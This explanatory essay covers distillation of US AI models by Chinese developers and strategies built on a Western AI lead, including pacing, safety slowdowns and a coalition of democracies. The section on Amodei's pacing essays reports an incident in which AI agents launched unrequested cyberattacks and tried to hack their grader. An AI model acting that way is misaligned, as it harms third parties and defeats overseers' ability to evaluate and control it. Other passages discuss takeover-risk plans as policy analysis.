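# Capability Leakage Through AI Outputs and Strategies Built on a Western AI Lead

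## What an AI lead is and how capability leaks through model outputs

Capability leakage occurs when a rival gains an AI model's abilities through the model's outputs, without stealing the model itself. A competitor can buy access to a powerful model, collect its answers, and use them to train its own. In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese ones of doing this on a very large scale, and the dispute soon reached Congress and talks between the two governments. Several strategies for advanced AI assume that the United States and its allies will stay ahead of China long enough to use their lead. Some proponents want time for safety research, while others want to assemble a coalition of democracies or to dominate outright. If ordinary sales of model access erode the lead, all of these plans become harder to carry out.

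### Meanings of "lead"

An AI lead is usually measured in time. If the best Chinese model in October can do what the best American model could do in March, the American lead is seven months. These comparisons cover frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, and normally rely on models that outsiders can test.

A country can also lead in chips. A model consists of weights, which are numbers (more than a trillion in the largest systems) that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its job well. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and more of them as use grows. "Compute" means the processing power used for both. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI. It cites an analysis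 in which Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, produces 4 percent as much compute in 2026 as the American firm NVIDIA.

Anthropic also distinguishes the quality of a country's models from how widely its own firms and agencies use them, and from how widely other countries use them. It concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, and by selling cheap, subsidised AI abroad.

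Comparisons of publicly available models leave out systems that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have also begun to keep their best models to themselves. The gap between the two countries' best private systems may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their public ones.

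"Western" is a loose label for the AI lead. The models are mostly American, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few others, but the chips they run on come from a supply chain that spans several countries. NVIDIA and AMD design processors in the United States, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make memory, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits, and Japanese firms supply equipment and materials. An American lead in models therefore depends on allied factories, several of them in East Asia.

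That supply chain lets the US and its allies use export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three successive US administrations have maintained or tightened these controls, and Washington announced further restrictions in November 2026. Unlike chips, which must be physically shipped across a border, a model's answers travel over the internet.

### How distillation works

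Most customers use a frontier model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to a model running on its developer's or a cloud company's machines and returns the replies. The model's weights stay on those machines. Distillation means training one model on the replies of another, usually stronger, model. Engineers call the model that produces the replies the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

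Suppose a developer has a model that is poor at probability. An engineer there asks a stronger model a hard question: how many rolls of a die does it take, on average, to get two sixes in a row? The reply includes the working. Let *a* be the expected number of rolls from the start, and *b* the expected number remaining when the last roll was a six. Each roll adds one to the count and has a five-in-six chance of returning to the start, so *a* = 1 + (5/6)*a* + (1/6)*b*, and *b* = 1 + (5/6)*a*. Solving these gives *a* = 42.

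The engineer saves the question and the worked answer together. During training, the weaker model receives the question and predicts the answer one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token the stronger model wrote more probable. For a question *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training lowers the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability that the weaker model assigns to each token given the question and the preceding tokens. One pair would teach the weaker model little beyond the number 42, but thousands of varied pairs can teach it the habit of naming the possible states and writing an equation for each, which carries over to problems that nobody asked the stronger model.

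Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues named the technique distillation in 2015. They trained the student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, which contain much more information than a single reply. Customers of a commercial model generally see only text, so Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks "synthetic data" better describes what companies now do.

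Such a project can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper while reviewing Chinese documents, and AsiaOne carried its report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

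Copying worked answers is only part of the practice. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four uses that a developer can make of a stronger model:

- **Synthetic data.** The stronger model writes new training material, such as invented scenarios and tasks, because the supply of good text on the internet is finite.
- **Reasoning traces.** The developer collects the step-by-step working that a model produces on the way to an answer, and trains the weaker model to reason in the same way.
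- **Data cleaning.** The stronger model goes through a training set that the developer already has and picks out duplicates, junk and subtle errors of reasoning.
- **Grading.** The stronger model marks the weaker model's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever earned a good mark.

Cleaning and grading pass the stronger model's judgement to the student. They are easy to overlook, since the student may never train on a sentence that the stronger model wrote. Grading also becomes more valuable as tasks get harder. A simple program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that only a very capable model can tell whether someone has converted a whole codebase into another programming language without breaking it.

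Distillation is not improper in itself. Developers distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, OpenAI sells tools for doing this, and the Allen Institute used distillation to build Olmo 3, a model whose weights anyone may download. Distillation is *unauthorised* when it breaks the provider's terms or access rules. US sources call this "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic forbids this without permission, and does not offer Claude commercially in China.

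Open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify, let leaked capability spread further. Several leading Chinese developers have released their models in this form. Once one of them has copied a skill from an American model and published the resulting weights, every other developer can learn from the copy, and no American company can refuse them access to it.

### The disclosed campaigns

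The main public accusations came within two weeks of each other in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China in which it accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

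Google published its own account the same day in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which it interpreted as an attempt to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google named no Chinese company and attributed such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world. It reported that its systems had recognised this campaign as it happened and protected the model's reasoning.

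On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. DeepSeek made by far the fewest requests, which included grading tasks and requests for written-out reasoning. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

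In a letter to the Senate dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank, combined the February and June disclosures in its October 2026 paper, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Its headline figures are at least 44.8 million exchanges and roughly 49,000 accounts, which matches the sum of Anthropic's two totals. The exchange counts for the four firms add up to slightly more, 45.35 million, because Anthropic rounded its February total down.

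The tally was already out of date by then, because in September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had reported campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The volumes it gave for five of them were far larger than the earlier ones. All figures in this table are Anthropic's own minimum counts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
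| DeepSeek | 150,000 | before 23 February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | before 23 February 2026 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | before 23 February 2026 | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September 2026 |
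| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | September 2026 |

The September rows come to about 190 million exchanges. Adding them to the SCSP total would count some of Alibaba's traffic twice, since the periods overlap. Not every exchange represents a copied answer. Most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean material that Zhipu had already collected. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

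Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges of February amounted to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens of training material. CNAS compares that with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples, and concludes that even a third of the February total would be orders of magnitude larger. That is somewhat overstated, because an equal third would be about eight to twenty times as large. The shares were also far from equal. DeepSeek made about one percent of the requests, or between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens by Lambert's method, which is less than the R1 set. The volumes for MiniMax in February and Alibaba by the summer were clearly large.

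Outsiders have not checked these counts, and SCSP labels them allegations by the provider. Anthropic is not a neutral party, since it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in arguing for tighter export controls. It does give grounds for its attributions, including network addresses and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The US government has made similar allegations. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024.

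The Reuters review is useful because it does not rely on the accusers. Its reporters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems. Companies have built software to automate distillation and hired specialists to prepare the training material.

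Beijing encourages distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, though AsiaOne notes that the government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. The examples in the review are also milder than Anthropic's allegations, since they come from openly published work, much of it on small models with narrow tasks. They show that the practice is common in China, but not how much it has contributed to the best Chinese models.

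### The Chinese reply

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collecting of American model outputs could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials answered that distillation is a standard technique of AI development. They were open to acting where conduct did amount to theft, according to a US official familiar with the exchange, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported.

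Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes a longer version of the Chinese case, mainly accusing the United States of a double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early American research models, learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models or from people's conversations with them, and nobody in Washington called that a threat to national security. The Fudan essay also cites Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor, which turned out to be built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker because Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use and trained them further. It didn't distill the model or need false accounts to access it.

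The reply is right about the technique but does not address the complaint about access. American companies concede that distillation is legitimate and object to the fraudulent accounts and violated terms of service. For anyone planning around a lead, though, the legal question matters less than how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up, and the two sides disagree sharply about that. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how the Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

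Even by the US government's account, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer still needs advanced chips to train and run the student model. But distillation may still save a rival months of work, and American companies can hardly make money from their models without letting customers see the outputs. If rivals can learn from the outputs a leader sells, what can the leader still plan to do with its lead?

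## Using a lead to buy time for safety work

One strategy is for the leading developer or country to slow down once its models become dangerous and use the extra months for testing and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). It can still reach the next stage before anyone else. On this view, the leader builds its lead early, while mistakes do little harm, and uses it later, when a mistake could be catastrophic.

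### How much time the plans assume

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that when several projects race to build a machine far more capable than any person, each neglects safety for fear of being overtaken. This pressure grows as the race gets closer, and a project far ahead can take more care. Bostrom judged a lead against the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months probably means that only one project is going through the takeoff at a time if it lasts days or weeks, but leaves several projects competing if it lasts many years.

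Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research and fit years of progress into a year or less. He argued that the United States should enter that period with enough of a lead to give some of it up for safety. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin, and that the difference between two months and two years could decide the outcome. He also worried about leaks, but mainly through theft, which distillation doesn't require. He wanted AI companies to guard their weights and research secrets against Chinese spies.

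In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls this strategy "burning the lead". He recalls that people working on AI safety treated it as their default plan until about 2023, when ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI and a global pause began to look more achievable. In Alexander's version, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't take it seriously. They spend the pause on alignment research, then release a superintelligence, hopefully an aligned one, just before that company would release its own. They wait that long to pause so they can do the research with AI that is itself nearly superintelligent. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and would prefer a global pause, but he defends it as a fallback against people who think a safety-minded company should stop whatever its rivals do.

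Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, assigned lead times to these possibilities in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He ordered the plans by the political will each one needs, and added a Plan E for a world with almost none.

| Plan | Where the time comes from | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | About 10 years |
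| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company gets a limited share of its compute | Little |
| E | Nobody makes much of an effort | Almost none |

Plans B and C use a lead to make time for safety work. Plan A gets its decade from an agreement under which rivals slow down too, and the team in Plan D has to do what it can inside a company that gives it little support. Plan C is rushed. After a few months, the company would hand the remaining work over to AI systems, in a transition that Greenblatt thought might be "janky".

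Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how much an extra month alone would reduce the risk, because the plans with more time also have more political will and more investment in safety. He concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

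### Amodei's pacing essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Pacing, as he called it, means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm that the company has done so. It doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

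Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for and had tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its performance. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

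Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can teach them more. He wrote that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Alexander would save the lead until late for much the same reason, that researchers can learn more from stronger models.

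The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition with China limits how far the first two steps can go. *The Race to What?* (Stefan Bauschard, 2026) recounts Amodei's view that developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei thinks those projects would then take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies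 militarily.

Under that rule, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but openly tries to widen the American lead. This objection is a real problem for the third step, but it matters less for the first two, which American companies could take without China's consent as long as the lead lasts.

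On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines US legislation. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His five principles cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these proposals. A developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*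 (2026).

Amodei again wanted both safety talks with China and firm export controls. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei also argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Each wait delays progress by less than its full length, because the developer's researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. But the wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Dewi Gould and J Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait, applied in the same way, would delay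 it by 37 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported similar results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumed, generously, that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days then delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining gained only two or three days because the rest of its research would continue, though Lifland thought this estimate slightly low. The two analyses use the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Still, both results fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, which would require a much longer wait or additional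 limits.

### A company's lead and a country's lead

Amodei's rule about China concerns a lead that no single company can use alone. If Anthropic alone stopped for four months, OpenAI or Google might pass it well before any Chinese developer did. A company's usable lead is its lead over the nearest capable developer that won't slow down with it. Alexander's two examples are one safety-minded company six months ahead of everyone else and two such companies with a joint lead of two months. Greenblatt's figures are lower for a company acting alone (2 to 9 months) than when the US government secures the time (1 to 3 years).

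If American developers at the frontier all agreed to slow down, the nearest one still at full speed would probably be Chinese, and the margin that counts would be the longer national lead. The idea had some support. By the evening of the day Amodei's first essay came out, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly endorsed the call, as Parekh noted in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). NVIDIA's Jensen Huang had taken the opposite position two days earlier. But the endorsements aren't binding, and Amodei himself wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need help from the government. Until that help comes, a company that wants to be careful has to plan around its closest American competitor.

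Amodei acknowledges that being in front speeds up the whole field, though it also gives a company more influence on how others behave. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that the safety standard it wants them to copy is still badly inadequate. If he is right that racing encourages others to race, a company that hurries to gain a six-month lead may bring the dangerous stage closer for everyone and lose some of those months before it can use them.

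### The objection that no lead is long enough

Lifland thinks the waiting period would help, but wants a longer one. His main disagreement with Amodei is over how long a slowdown is needed. Amodei wrote in Part 2 that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small, and said little about international coordination. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He doesn't expect researchers to work out with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with help from AI.

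A lead also helps safety only if the company ahead is willing to slow down. A nine-month lead would not help if the company used the time to stay nine months ahead. In the AI Futures Project's long scenario *AI 2040*, Lifland, Greenblatt and four others write that they don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down unilaterally to reduce the danger.

Part of this dispute is about the goal. In September Amodei claimed only that a year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk, which is compatible with Lifland's view that it could not make the risk *very small*. Greenblatt's estimates fit both claims. He thought that even ten years and an international agreement would leave a 7 percent chance of takeover, but that the chance would be many times higher if nobody made an effort. If each month of safety work removes some risk, a short lead is worth using even though it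 will end too soon. Whether companies and governments should rely on a lead is a harder question, and Lifland has the better argument there, because nobody knows how long alignment will take and that time does not depend on the size of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project's Plan B applies if those talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. American developers would then resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

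The opening pause would use up some of the lead, leaving less for Plan B. Unless China slowed down during the talks, a year of unsuccessful negotiation would shorten the US lead by a year. Lifland accepts that loss because he thinks only an agreement can provide enough time. Someone less optimistic about reaching one has a reason to keep the lead for later, as Alexander does.

### The objection that any slowdown helps China

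Other critics think Amodei would give away too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Elliot Leavy argues that pacing threatens both ways to win the AI race, which are owning the open-weight model that everybody else builds on and reaching superintelligence first. Inspections, tests before release and the power to recall a model don't suit open-weight models. China already leads the open-weight market, and Leavy cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

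The point about open-weight models is fair, but it concerns adoption, and a country could lose customers abroad without losing its lead at the frontier. The objection about superintelligence is weaker than it looks. Amodei's rule allows American developers to slow by no more than the lead, so they still get there first if they follow it. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a delay of about four months, which would lose the race only if China is less than four months behind or speeds up in the meantime.

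Amodei's rule, however, requires someone to know how long the lead is. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead covers and how long it will last, and the private systems on both sides add to the uncertainty. A government that believes it is nine months ahead when it is only three months ahead would lose its lead by following the rule exactly.

China might also act before the American advantage becomes permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might do this by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Slowing down near that point would give China more time to act, though a visible slowdown might also make human-level AI look less imminent.

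### The premise that leakage attacks

Leakage casts doubt on the premise that the leader controls its margin, and that the margin shrinks only when the leader chooses to use it. It doesn't affect the argument that extra time is useful.

A company that is six months ahead could pause for five and resume with a one-month lead, but only if its rivals' speed doesn't depend on the leader. Rivals that train on the leader's outputs get some of their speed from it. The leader may have lost some of its six months before it decides to slow down, and it may lose more during the pause, because a company that has stopped improving its models will normally keep selling them. Alexander's version is especially exposed because the leader resumes at the last possible moment. With a joint lead of two months, misjudging the rival's progress by a few weeks could be enough to lose the lead.

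A leader has some control over this because it can keep its strongest model away from the public, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. But it then forgoes sales that help pay for its lead, and rivals can still learn from its older models, which remain on the market.

The proposed waiting period has a similar gap. As Amodei describes it, the rule limits how a developer may use a new model in its own research, but doesn't by itself forbid selling access to customers. An American company could therefore give up 60 days of using its best model to build a better one, while a Chinese developer used that model's answers, obtained through false accounts, to improve its own. A separate rule on release could close the gap, and Amodei does want the government to be able to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

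In its policy paper on 2028, Anthropic blames distillation attacks and the evasion of export controls for letting Chinese developers trail so closely. It suggests that stopping both might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. By his own company's account, then, the United States can be sure of having that much time only if it first stops the leaks.

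## Using a lead for dominance or for a coalition of democracies

A lead in AI could also give a country power over others. Two plans of this kind are easy to confuse, because both are meant to make the United States and its allies militarily stronger than any rival. A country that seeks dominance wants an advantage so large that no rival can resist it. A coalition of democracies needs a smaller advantage and shares AI's benefits with countries that support it, until even its opponents would do better to accept the same bargain.

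### Dominance

Bostrom calls the goal a "decisive strategic advantage", which *Superintelligence* defines as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. The lead needed depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A six-month lead could be decisive if the whole takeoff happened within that time, but would matter little if the takeoff lasted many years.

Aschenbrenner made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, using the 1991 Gulf War as his benchmark. An American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost only 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He argued that superintelligence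 would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal at least ten years of technology, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. If AI improved itself very quickly, he thought "mere months" might be enough.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to overcome them too. He thought better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He thinks a nuclear power could defend its weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Nobody can settle this in advance,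 but the attacker has the harder job, because a country that found nine of its rival's ten submarines could still lose several cities to the tenth.

Better models alone would therefore rarely be enough. The leader would have to turn them into weapons and factories, which takes chips, electricity and time. Aschenbrenner allowed for one shortcut, in which the first superintelligences, before being widely deployed, shut down an opponent's armed forces by hacking. Either way, the lead has to last until the rival can no longer resist or has accepted terms. After that, the leader could keep its advantage by stopping the rival's AI programme.

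### The entente strategy

Amodei set out the coalition plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

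The coalition would then use its military superiority as a threat while offering a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they too would be better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He warned that this would be very difficult and would require extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and when to share.

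He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner also cites the nuclear precedent, as the only approach shown to work. The precedent supports the coalition plan less well than either man suggests. When President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace in 1953, the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the Soviet Union helped to write, didn't open for signature until 1968. So although the United States had no nuclear monopoly, it did recruit other countries. But this took about fifteen years and the cooperation of its main rival.

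Aschenbrenner also wanted a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules for its safety. This deal would settle the terms after victory, whereas in Amodei's plan the bargaining starts earlier and each country that joins is supposed to help the coalition win.

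In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's position moved closer to dominance. He feared a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to design the next and the leader becomes very hard to catch. He thought other countries could defend themselves only with similarly powerful AI, and he wasn't confident that nuclear weapons would still deter a country that had it. He wrote that a democratic coalition with "predominance" in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. A temporary advantage would hardly be enough for that. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark reports that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he argues that it goes against America's own security interests.

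A lead of this size would also be dangerous at home. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if an AI can overpower other states, the few people who control it have the same advantage over their own country, which makes a coup much easier. Amodei, who shares this worry, would forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own people, and he wants more than a handful of "fingers on the button" of any drone army. But a government racing for dominance would have strong reasons to work fast and in secret, which would make such limits hard to enforce.

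### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper on 2028, published in May 2026, gives the coalition plan a specific target and date. It describes two scenarios in which "transformative" AI has already arrived. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. If an American company releases a model in 2028 that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules and norms for advanced AI.

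Anthropic cautions that calling the competition a "race", as it sometimes does itself, can falsely suggest that there is a finish line. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience. It considers intelligence the most important because better models also win customers.

| Front | With a 12 to 24 month lead | Without it |
|---|---|---|
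| Intelligence: who builds the best models | Only American companies are at the frontier | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption: who uses AI best at home | AI transforms finance, medicine and other industries, and American and allied defenders keep Chinese hackers out | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, including in its armed forces |
| Global distribution: whose AI other countries use | American AI runs most of the world economy, and Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheap, adequate AI, especially in poorer countries |

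Resilience means keeping a country politically stable while AI disrupts its economy. Anthropic expects this to matter but leaves it out of both scenarios. This is a large omission because a country could win on the other three fronts and still govern itself too poorly to use its advantage.

In the good scenario, the advantages reinforce one another. The lead attracts allies and talented researchers, the allies enlarge the market for American AI, and the United States gains leverage over the Chinese government on trade and AI safety. To bring this about, Anthropic wants the US government to close the gaps in its export controls, act against distillation, and promote American AI exports. It adds that a chip shortage would itself make distillation harder.

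The two scenarios are closer than they look. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the American lead was "at least several months", and in its bad scenario China is "only a few months behind" in 2028, so failure would leave the gap much as it was when the paper came out. The bad scenario is so much worse because Anthropic assumes that models will be far more powerful by then and that China will put them to use quickly. Anthropic doesn't show why a one-year lead would be enough to set the world's rules when a six-month lead would not.

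### What a rival a few months behind would change

For a country that seeks dominance, the damage depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves gradually, a lead of a few months brings no dominance, because other states can build their own systems and maintain rough parity, as Katzke and Futerman argue. If AI improves explosively, a few months could be decisive, but the leader would have to disarm a nuclear power before that power reached the same stage, using systems it had barely tested.

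Pursuing dominance also takes time away from safety work. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead large enough for both, and gave the example of a six-month delay for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months after such a delay, while one four months ahead would be two months behind.

A coalition would lose its bargaining power more slowly. A government has little reason to side with the democracies for the next decade in return for their AI if a Chinese company will offer something nearly as good in four months, at a lower price. It has much more reason to do so if the gap is eighteen months and widens every year. The coalition could also offer chips and data centres, which China might be unable to match even if its models were equally good. A lead in compute may therefore suit this plan better than a lead in models. That lead would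 have to last for years, because alliances and trade agreements take years to build.

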